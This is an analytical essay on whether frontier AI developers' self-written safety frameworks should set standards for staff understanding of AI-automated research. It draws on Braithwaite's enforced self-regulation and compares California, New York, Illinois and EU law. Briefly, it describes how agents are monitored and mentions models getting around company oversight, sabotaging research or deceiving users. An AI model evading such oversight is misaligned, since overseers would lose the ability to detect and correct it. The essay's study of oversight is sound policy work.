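# Enforced self-regulation, meta-regulation and frontier AI safety frameworks: who should set the standard for human understanding?

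## Background: safety frameworks and the shrinking human part in AI research

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks from them. Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and several others have one. These developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and some governments now require them by law. In the three years since, the developers have passed a growing share of their research to AI systems, and their staff now approve much work that they did not do themselves. Regulators therefore face the new question of whether the rules that developers write for themselves should also cover how well their people understand what the company is building.

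### How a framework works

In most frameworks, the developer first names a capability that would make a model dangerous, then chooses tests that would reveal it, and finally commits to stronger protections for any model that has it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which reproduces a clear example from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in March 2025.

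The example is a capability threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. Anthropic assessed this by comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could have achieved using the online resources of 2023. It assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year, but started without specialist knowledge. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evidence included trials of how much the model helped novices. Crossing the threshold triggered a higher standard of safeguards, which in frameworks of this kind means tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and stronger measures against misuse by customers.

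METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in eight and conditions for halting development in seven. Developers also set different limits on risk. OpenAI's early framework graded each risk from "low" to "critical" and ruled out deploying any model that still scored above "medium" after safeguards. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, wrote mainly about risks to its own customers.

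In all twelve cases, though, the developer writes its own framework. It picks the capability, designs the test, reads the result and judges whether the safeguards are enough. METR says these policies are meant to keep risk to an acceptable level, and adds in a footnote that there is no consensus on what level is acceptable. Because a company chooses its own promises, it can keep every one of them and still run more risk than the public would accept.

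### From voluntary documents to legal duties

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By March 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nobody had the power to enforce them. Since then California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written parts of the practice into law.

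Developers listed automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design, build and test other AI systems, as a danger early on. METR names it as one of the three threats that frameworks most often cover, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The worry is that models able to do research as well as a human expert would speed up AI development. But the frameworks treat this as a property of the model, so developers test whether a model could do their researchers' work rather than whether the researchers can still explain that work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that they know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on evidence of human understanding.

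### How much of the research AI now does

AI research involves choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can do any amount of this work, from suggesting a hypothesis to carrying out every stage with teams of agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps).

The change is easiest to see in code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and company cofounder Jack Clark, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that put AI's share of new code at 75% or more at each company. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that lines of code almost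 certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

The share of code is also a poor guide to who does the thinking, so in September 2026 Anthropic published a broader figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic used a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. As of August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. On this scale, as Bodkin and colleagues quote it, an AI that leads completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a human "supervises, course-corrects,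 and approves outputs". AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and Claude did not operate with full autonomy in any part of it.

The 26% figure is an AI's estimate of AI's own part in the work. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. An error common to both copies of Claude would therefore affect the figure. Such an error would not easily explain the steep rise since the spring, but the exact level is less certain than a two-digit percentage suggests.

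OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar shift on a different measure. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

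Outsiders have had a partial view of how this affects the pace of research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises an eleven-week METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Estimates of the pace of improvement range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot narrow that range themselves.

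Developers, too, have trouble telling whether their models have crossed the thresholds they set. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's judgement on automated research then rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

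### Why this threatens human understanding

People used to learn how a system worked by building it. When AI builds it, they have to learn by reading, and there is far more to read. Anthropic expects that if staff cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it, human review will become the bottleneck in AI development. For a developer in a race, the obvious solution is to let AI review the code too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already reads every proposed change to the codebase. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Automated review can therefore improve safety even while staff know less and less about the code.

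Software also does most of the monitoring of agents. KSL reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that software screened every action before it went ahead. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and, according to IT之家, about 50 of those reach a human.

Some of the people involved describe the effect on themselves. One Anthropic employee wrote of days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These are individual remarks, and nobody has published a measurement of how common the experience is. The closest experimental evidence Bodkin and colleagues cite is a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin, who randomly assigned AI help to software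 developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Developers who had the help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. The result applies most directly to the next generation of staff, because senior researchers bring years of knowledge to an agent's output.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that oversight depends on understanding, so less understanding means less oversight. They define a person or organisation as having oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for example by checking AI-written work for errors. By this definition, a manager who can stop any experiment but cannot tell which one to stop has little oversight. Under Epoch AI's definition of work that an AI "leads", the human approves the outputs,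 but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition does not require the human to understand them.

What Chan and colleagues ultimately want to track is the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

They distinguish both quantities from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff time and tools an organisation could devote to oversight. A company may have ample capacity but not use it, through negligence or to save money.

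Automation can widen or narrow the gap. It increases the need for oversight, because agents produce more experiments and decisions to check and each decision matters more when progress is fast. It can also reduce the oversight a developer achieves. A company may employ fewer researchers, those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors, and results may become harder to follow, for instance if they rest on new mathematics. But AI can also free researchers from routine work, and agents leave far more complete logs than any human does. AI tools may come to find faults better or more cheaply than people do, and better models may make fewer mistakes. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effects will prevail, and they add that researchers might spend the hours they save on making models more capable instead of on checking them. Whether the gap closes therefore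 depends partly on management decisions, which law can influence.

### What there is to understand

"Understanding AI" can refer to three different objects, and automation affects each of them differently.

The smallest is a single piece of code or experiment. Understanding it means being able to explain what it does, why its makers designed it that way and how it can fail. Staff gained this knowledge almost automatically when they wrote the code themselves, and it is the first thing they lose when they stop reading the code.

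Understanding the research process as a whole is a separate matter. It means knowing which experiments the agents are running and why, how the results feed into the next model, and where an error or sabotage could enter. A researcher might be able to explain each of ten experiments without knowing why the agents chose them. A research director may have a good view of the programme but no knowledge of the code beneath it. Chan and colleagues' definition is about the process as a whole.

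The inner workings of a trained model emerge from training rather than being written by anyone, and engineers cannot yet work out a model's behaviour from its code or weights. Staff have never had this understanding to lose, so the danger here is that research into how models work falls further behind the models. In their proposal, Bodkin and colleagues would expect staff to know the design, the behaviour of the code and the research process in depth, but would not ask them to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour any better than the field in general can. A developer could meet a demanding standard for code and still be unable to say why its model deceives a user. No developer today could meet a standard that demanded a full account of the model's inner workings.

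### The question and the main answers

Legal scholars use the term enforced self-regulation for a system in which each firm must write its own rules, a public agency approves or rejects them, and breaking them is an offence. For frontier AI, this would require developers to set targets for how well their staff understand the AI systems and research they are responsible for. Should the law impose that duty, and who should decide how much understanding is enough?

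Supporters answer that developers should write the targets under public supervision, because they know their own research best and a written target gives a regulator something to enforce. Critics reply that developers would define adequate understanding as whatever their staff already have, and would gain legal approval for it. Others would have someone other than developers set the standard, either a public authority that fixes a minimum or independent examiners who question staff directly, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. Sceptics argue that nobody can yet define or measure understanding well enough to set any legal target, so developers would end up managing whatever is easiest to count.

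## How enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation work

Enforced self-regulation began as a proposal for controlling corporate crime. By 1982 the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite had spent four years on research that included interviews with more than 200 senior executives, and had come to distrust both government regulation and self-regulation. Governments were slow to write detailed rules, which then tended to lock an industry into the best methods available when the rules were written. Companies that regulated themselves knew more about their own operations than any inspector did, but they usually ignored advice when they expected only costs from following it. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed that companies write their own rules and the state enforce them.

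### Braithwaite's model, step by step

The process starts when the state legally requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances, so a self-employed chemicals wholesaler would need a much simpler environmental code than DuPont. To deter companies from escaping regulation by writing nothing, Braithwaite suggests punishing the absence of rules more severely than a breach of them. Smaller firms could take a standard package from the agency or copy another company's rules from a public register.

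The company submits its draft to a regulatory agency, which approves it or sends it back if it is too lax. Citizens' groups and other interested parties comment at this stage. The legislature sets minimum standards, and the agency may not approve a draft that falls below them.

Braithwaite uses coal mining to show that such a minimum can be more than a platitude. Congress could forbid the mine safety agency to approve any company rules that did not promise better safety than the existing federal statute. It could tell the agency not to accept current industry practice as good enough, given that 0.75 per thousand American underground miners died at work in 1974, against 0.19 in Britain. It could also order the agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year, or to treat the safest large producers as the benchmark for the rest. Above the minimum, rules may differ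 between companies, and the agency can ask more of firms that can comply cheaply. Braithwaite would allow no variation for a few hazards. The limit on coal dust, for example, should be national and non-negotiable, and a mine that cannot meet it should close.

Once the agency has approved the rules, the company does most of the enforcing. It must set up an independent internal compliance group, which looks for violations and recommends discipline. Government inspectors mainly monitor this group. They check that it is independent and tough, and they look at how many violators the company has disciplined and how severely. They also carry out occasional spot checks of the company itself, partly to keep the group alert, and they directly inspect firms too small to support a compliance group.

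In an ordinary company, managers can overrule the compliance department without anyone outside knowing. Under Braithwaite's model, the compliance director must tell the agency whenever management refuses to correct a violation or to act on a recommendation for discipline. A director who fails to report a refusal commits a crime. The director might also have to sign a quarterly declaration that the company had corrected or reported every violation the compliance department had found.

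The group's routine reports stay confidential, however. Braithwaite took this idea from a dispute over drug testing. In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required testing laboratories to have internal quality assurance units. Companies objected that staff would write less frankly if they knew officials would read their reports, and the FDA agreed not to ask for the reports in routine inspections. Braithwaite's compromise lets a company keep its secrets as long as it follows its compliance group's advice. Inspectors who independently discover an uncorrected violation can still prosecute it. He recommends further protections, such as having the director answer to the chief executive or a board committee and telling the agency why a director has been dismissed. He concedes that none of them can guarantee independence.

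Finally, breaking the approved rules is an offence, even though a private company wrote them. Braithwaite found no country with the complete scheme, but most of its parts were in use. Airlines proposed flight paths and safety equipment for each new route, aviation authorities approved them, and in Australia a breach could lead to prison. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for departing from the approved plan. A federal appeals court upheld penalties against Chrysler for building cars that differed from the specifications in its emissions certificate. Chrysler argued that the cars still met the federal emissions standard, but the court held that this did not excuse the breach. A company under enforced self-regulation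 is therefore bound by the rules it wrote, even where they go beyond the legal minimum.

### The accounting example

Braithwaite's main example is company accounts. Most countries require accounts to be "true and fair" or to follow accepted accounting standards. Prosecutors struggle to enforce such phrases because an accused company can easily find an eminent accountant who considers its practices acceptable. A legislature could write exact rules instead, but no single set would suit a bank, a manufacturer and a backyard business.

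Under enforced self-regulation, each company would write accounting rules specific to its own business but similar enough to those of other companies for investors to compare the results. The agency would ratify the rules, and investors could read them. Any departure from the ratified rules would by definition be an unacceptable accounting practice and a punishable offence. A court would only have to decide whether the company did what its rules required, and would no longer have to decide what "fair" means. The company would need an internal audit group in addition to its outside auditors.

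"Adequate understanding" of AI research is at least as vague as "true and fair", but a target written by the developer could give courts a standard they can apply. The agency would have to spot a weak target before approving it, because after approval prosecutors could charge the developer only with breaking its own rule.

### The enforcement pyramid

Braithwaite (1982) says little about what an agency should do first when a company breaks its rules. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) answered this question in *Responsive Regulation* and made enforced self-regulation part of a larger theory. They argue that businesspeople have mixed motives. Many comply most of the time because it is the law, some comply only when it is profitable, and the same manager may do either on different days. An agency that begins with punishment insults people who meant to comply and teaches them to resist. But if an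 agency never goes beyond persuasion, companies that care only about money will take advantage.

Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want agencies to begin with persuasion and escalate only when a company fails to respond. They draw the available measures as a pyramid, wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. In their example, an inspector first tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. After that, it can suspend the company's licence or shut the plant temporarily and, as a last resort, revoke the licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the agency returns to milder measures.

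The middle levels matter as much as the top. An agency whose only real power is to close a company down can rarely use it, because the public would find closure far too harsh for most offences, and companies know this. Scott, in *The Regulatory State and Beyond*, calls a set of powers with nothing between a warning and a drastic sanction a "broken pyramid". His example of a well-built one is Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007, which lets the regulator issue compliance notices, obtain written undertakings, seek prohibition orders and issue fixed payment notices before it prosecutes. Graduated penalties also remove the savings a company could otherwise make by putting off compliance and haggling over the terms.

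A second pyramid applies to whole industries. Voluntary self-regulation is at the base, followed by enforced self-regulation, then government rules with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and finally government rules with automatic punishment. In this scheme, an industry may write its own rules only while it does so responsibly, and the government should make clear in advance that it is willing to take over.

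Some evidence for the idea comes from a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which identified a cluster that Ayres and Braithwaite call "benign big guns". These agencies had powers such as taking over a bank, stopping production on an oil rig or keeping a new drug off the market, but hardly ever used them. This could be because the threat worked or because the agencies were reluctant to act.

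Scott reports a different worry among lawyers, that responsive enforcement treats similar offences differently depending on how the offender behaves, whereas the rule of law calls for rules that apply to everyone alike. Scott proposes requiring agencies to publish their enforcement policies and the actions they take under them, so that companies can at least predict the response.

### Why repeated dealings can favour compliance

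Ayres and Braithwaite also give a mathematical argument for starting gently and then escalating. They take it from John Scholz, who modelled pollution control as a game between a firm and an agency. The firm can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade it. The agency can be flexible about technical breaches or enforce every rule to the letter. Scholz illustrates the game with figures for the sulphur removed from the air each year and the yearly cost to the firm.

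| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

If the two meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gets 25 more tons removed by enforcing to the letter, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose the hostile option and end up in the bottom right corner, with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would have preferred the top left, where the air is cleaner and the firm pays less.

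The result can change when they expect to meet again. Suppose the agency plays "tit for tat": it is flexible until the firm evades, enforces to the letter in the following year, and becomes flexible again once the firm has complied. A firm that evades for one year saves $1 million. The next year it returns to compliance while the agency is still punishing it, and pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, stand for the weight the firm gives to next year's money compared with this year's. Compliance is then the better choice when the later loss is at least as large as the immediate saving:

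2δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ ½

A firm that plans to evade every year faces the same threshold. It saves $1 million once, then pays an extra $1 million in every later year. Those extra payments are worth $δ/(1 − δ) million today, which reaches $1 million at δ = ½.

The weight δ falls if a firm is impatient or doubts that there will be another round. This is a problem for frontier AI because a developer that expects the next year to decide the race may care little about how a regulator will treat it afterwards. The example also assumes that the agency notices when the firm evades. An agency can measure sulphur, but it cannot retaliate against a shortfall in staff understanding that it cannot detect.

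### Public-interest groups as a third party

When the same inspector deals with the same firm year after year, cooperation grows, but so does the danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firm it is meant to control. Agencies usually guard against capture by rotating inspectors, but rotation also breaks up the relationships that cooperation depends on.

Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a change in what the agency cares about:

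agency's payoff = (1 − α) × public's payoff + α × firm's payoff

At α = 0 the agency cares only about the public benefit, and at α = 1 it wants exactly what the firm wants. If we assume for illustration that each ton of sulphur removed is worth $40,000 to the public, Scholz's figures imply that once α passes one third, the agency does better by being flexible even towards a firm that evades. The firm can then evade every year without being punished, which removes the threat behind tit for tat.

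Some sympathy for the firm is still useful. An agency that counts only tons removed will be tempted to demand more from a firm that has already done what it should. Ayres and Braithwaite call capture "efficient" when it stops an agency from doing this and turns mutual hostility into cooperation. They call it "inefficient" when a previously cooperative firm begins to cheat and the agency lets it. "Zero-sum" capture falls between the two. The relationship moves from hostility to tolerated cheating, so the firm gains and the public loses, and the total may rise or fall.

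Their solution, which they call tripartism, is to bring in a public-interest group as a third party with three powers. The group sees all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue or prosecute under the same statute as the regulator. It can therefore act on its own if the regulator ignores a violation, so a firm that wants to cheat safely must win over the group as well. If there are N such groups and each costs as much to win over as the regulator, the firm must spend N + 1 times as much on lobbying.

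Workplace safety is their simplest example. Elected union representatives would accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit, receive the report and have the same right as the inspector to pursue enforcement. When they wrote, most Australian states had recently moved in this direction. A trade union defending its own members counts as a public-interest group in this sense, because the test is which group is best placed to defend the interest the statute protects.

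Groups can be captured too, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete for the seat, and rival candidates within a group to be able to unseat a representative who becomes too friendly with the firm. The opposite risk is that a group will sue companies that are cooperating in good faith, so Ayres and Braithwaite also want groups to learn to be as reasonable as good inspectors. They add that legal rights are of little use to a group that cannot follow the technical argument, and that the state may have to pay for expert help. For AI research, that help would be expensive.

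The 1992 book also revised the original model. Where feasible, public-interest groups would join the company's internal inspection group as well as comment on its draft rules. Agencies could also publish default rules for any company that does not write its own. If the defaults are strict, a company that wants something different has to propose and justify it. An approved company rule can replace a default but cannot go below a statutory minimum.

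### Meta-regulation

Under Braithwaite's model, an agency can establish that a factory followed its approved safety rules without learning whether the rules keep workers safe. To address this gap, Parker (2002) argues in *Meta-regulation* that the law should force companies to evaluate their own self-regulation and report the results, so that regulators can judge whether it is achieving its purpose, such as safe workplaces or equal opportunity. She calls this evaluation of a company's self-evaluation the "triple loop".

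Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, describes three phases through which a company comes to take a public goal seriously: managers commit to responding, the company acquires the skills and knowledge it needs, and the goal becomes part of how the company runs. Regulators and outside groups have to keep pressure on the company at each phase, and their demand for evaluation at the end is meant to start the cycle again. Compliance staff and in-house lawyers matter in this account because they bring outside values into the company. Parker also acknowledges critics who think negotiating over compliance hides a real conflict between business and the public.

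The terminology is unsettled. Coglianese and Mendelson (2010), in *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, define meta-regulation and self-regulation as separate alternatives to "command-and-control" regulation, in which the state issues orders and threatens sanctions. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, defines meta-regulation as "deliberate efforts to induce private firms to create their own internal regulations". Voluntary self-regulation needs no such effort from an outside regulator. According to *What is meta-regulation?*, a page introducing a book on the subject, the term is probably best known in a narrower sense, in which a business develops its own rules and submits them to a regulator for approval. This is close to Braithwaite's model. In the broader sense, enforced self-regulation is one strict form of meta-regulation.

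The word "deliberate" excludes regulators who merely stand aside. Coglianese applies this test to a book by Fiona Simon that criticises meta-regulation using evidence from Australian electricity markets. He objects that the regulators she studied were passive, defensive and weak, and that she had documented abdication. The distinction is fair, but defenders of meta-regulation could abuse it by disowning every failure afterwards. It is useful only if they say in advance what a regulator must do for a scheme to count as meta-regulation.

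### Management-based regulation and when to choose it

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) ask when a government should use rules of this kind. They divide a company's activity into planning, acting and producing results, and classify regulation by the stage it targets. Technology-based regulation specifies the equipment or methods companies must use. Performance-based regulation sets a required result, such as a limit on emissions, and leaves the method to the company. Management-based regulation targets planning by requiring the company to study its own risks and draw up procedures for controlling them.

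The choice depends on what the government can find out at reasonable cost. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, officials can identify a good method and require every company to use it. If officials can measure results cheaply, they can set a performance standard. Management-based regulation is easiest to justify when companies differ or change quickly and their results are also hard to measure.

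Human understanding of AI research seems to fit that description. Research methods change within months, and no accepted test shows how well a developer's staff understand their work. But Coglianese and Lazer say the benefits in such cases are only potential. The government still has to make companies plan with the public's interests in mind and carry out their plans. The measurement problem that rules out a performance standard also makes it harder to tell a good plan from a bad one.

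They regard enforced self-regulation as a close relative, but several features of Braithwaite's model are optional in theirs. American meat and poultry processors must identify the points where food could become contaminated, set limits for each point, monitor them and keep records. Processors can use their plans without prior government approval, though inspectors can later find them inadequate. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but firms have no duty to follow it.

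Whether a duty to plan is enough depends on how far private and public interests overlap. Coglianese and Lazer give a numerical example. A firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and otherwise expects to gain nothing. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose the regulator can force the firm to act on what it finds, and that there is also a 10% chance of finding a problem that costs $2 million to fix:

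(0.1 × $1 million) − (0.1 × $2 million) = −$100,000

If a law only requires companies to act on what they find, they are better off not looking, so the law must also require them to investigate. Coglianese and Lazer think most cases call for both duties, since firms left to themselves would neither plan enough nor carry out the costly parts of their plans. An AI developer that had to fix every gap in its staff's understanding would similarly have a reason not to test its staff.

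Regulators must also decide how specific their requirements should be. The Massachusetts law calls for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, which leaves inspectors little to enforce. Federal rules on chemical accidents list eight matters that operating procedures must cover, from start-up to emergency shutdown, and require refresher training at least every three years. Detailed rules like these are easier to enforce, but too much detail removes the flexibility that made management-based regulation attractive.

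### A checklist of the model's elements

The following list combines Braithwaite's 1982 model with the escalation and the stronger role for outside groups that he and Ayres added in 1992.

1. The law compels each firm to write rules for its own operations and punishes a firm that writes none.
2. The legislature sets minimum standards that no firm's rules may fall below.
3. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back for revision.
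4. Public-interest groups comment on the draft. In the 1992 version they also see the regulator's information, take part in negotiations and can bring enforcement actions themselves.
5. An independent compliance group inside the firm enforces the rules.
6. The head of that group must report to the agency when management overrules it, and commits a crime by failing to do so.
7. Government inspectors audit the compliance group and carry out some spot checks of their own.
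8. Breaking the approved rules is punishable by law, even if the firm still meets the statutory minimum.
9. The agency can escalate by steps, from persuasion to closing the firm, and the government can replace the industry's own rules with direct regulation if self-regulation fails.

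## How far current AI laws follow these models

No frontier AI law fully follows Braithwaite's model. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all expect large developers to write safety frameworks, and the three states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. But none of the four requires a public body to approve a framework before it takes effect.

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (DWT, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The main duties in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) apply only to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

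The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) became law on 6 July 2026 and copies much of California's text. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois law's framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028.

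In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these broad duties into detailed measures, including a duty to write a safety framework. Signing the Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the European Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

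The table compares the four regimes with the nine elements of the model, and an extra row covers how a developer may change its rules.

| Element | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty to write rules | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | For signatories of the Code; others must show adequate alternatives |
| 2. Minimum standard | Ten topics, no level of safety | The same topics, "in detail" | The same ten topics | Measurable risk tiers, a safety margin and up-to-date methods; the developer decides what risk is acceptable |
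| 3. Prior public approval | No | No | No | No, but the AI Office receives the framework and can object later |
| 4. Role for public-interest groups | None | None | None | None in writing a developer's framework |
| 5. Independent compliance group | Developer describes its own governance | As in California | As in California, and an auditor assesses it | Suggested structure separates risk monitoring from research and product teams |
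| 6. Duty to report being overruled | No, but the law protects some staff who report | No | As in California | No, but the Code forbids retaliation |
| 7. Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly private audit | Outside testing of models, with exceptions; Commission can demand information and access |
| 8. Penalty for breaking own rules | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | As in New York | Only if the breach also violates the Act: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
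| 9. Escalating sanctions | Civil penalty only | Civil penalties only | Civil penalties only | Information requests, model access, fines, recall |
| Changing the rules | Developer publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | As in California | As in California | AI Office receives the new version within five business days |

### What a framework must contain

The three state laws list the same ten topics. A developer must describe how it uses recognised standards, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, and reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover its use of outside assessors, updates to the framework, the security of model weights, its response to incidents and its internal governance. The last topic is the risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model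 gets around the company's oversight.

The laws set a minimum for the topics a framework must cover, so a framework could address all ten of SB 53's topics and promise very little under each. Braithwaite's minimum for coal mines, by contrast, was a level of safety. The laws define a catastrophe, roughly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, but they do not state how likely one may be before a developer has to stop.

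New York's RAISE Act is worded slightly more strictly than California's law. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The stricter wording could rule out the vaguest documents. How much detail California will expect is still open, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

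Samwald and colleagues set a higher minimum in the EU Code. A signatory must define measurable tiers for each of the Code's four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It must also estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far and add a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may continue developing or selling a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The Code comes close to a fixed standard on security. Signatories must protect their models against, among others, a team comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

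The signatory still decides what level of risk is acceptable, but must justify its choice. The Code also requires "state of the art" methods, which it defines as going beyond what providers of such models already accept as best practice. This follows Braithwaite's advice not to treat current industry practice as good enough. But a handful of developers do much of the work that defines the state of the art, so they influence the standard they will be held to by the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

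### Binding rules that nobody has to approve

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and penalises the developer if it fails to follow that framework. The law is enforced self-regulation in this respect, because a company is bound even by promises that go beyond what California requires, as Chrysler was bound by its emissions certificate.

California's law departs from Braithwaite's model at the approval stage. The developer posts its framework on its website, and no agency has to read it first or can send it back. California's Attorney General can sue a developer whose framework is not a "compliant document", for example because it omits one of the ten topics. The text does not let the Attorney General reject a framework that covers every topic but sets its thresholds too high.

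Without an approval step, SB 53's penalty gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer vague promises, because the Attorney General can enforce a precise promise but can do almost nothing with a vague one. If one developer promises that two senior researchers will review every change to its training code, it could break that promise within a day. A developer that promises only "appropriate human review" could hardly break its promise at all, although its rule is much weaker. Under Braithwaite's model, the agency would have sent the second framework back.

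New York's RAISE Act creates the beginnings of a supervisor, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that is funded by the developers and can make rules. The office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks and adding other reporting duties, but the Act does not expressly give it the power to reject a framework. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Illinois will require a similar statement from January 2027.

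In Europe, the AI Office at least sees the framework. Under the Code, a signatory must finalize its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, and must give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. The Office should therefore have about a week with the framework before release, although release does not require its approval. It can challenge the framework afterwards, because following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. American meat processors' safety plans work in much the same way.

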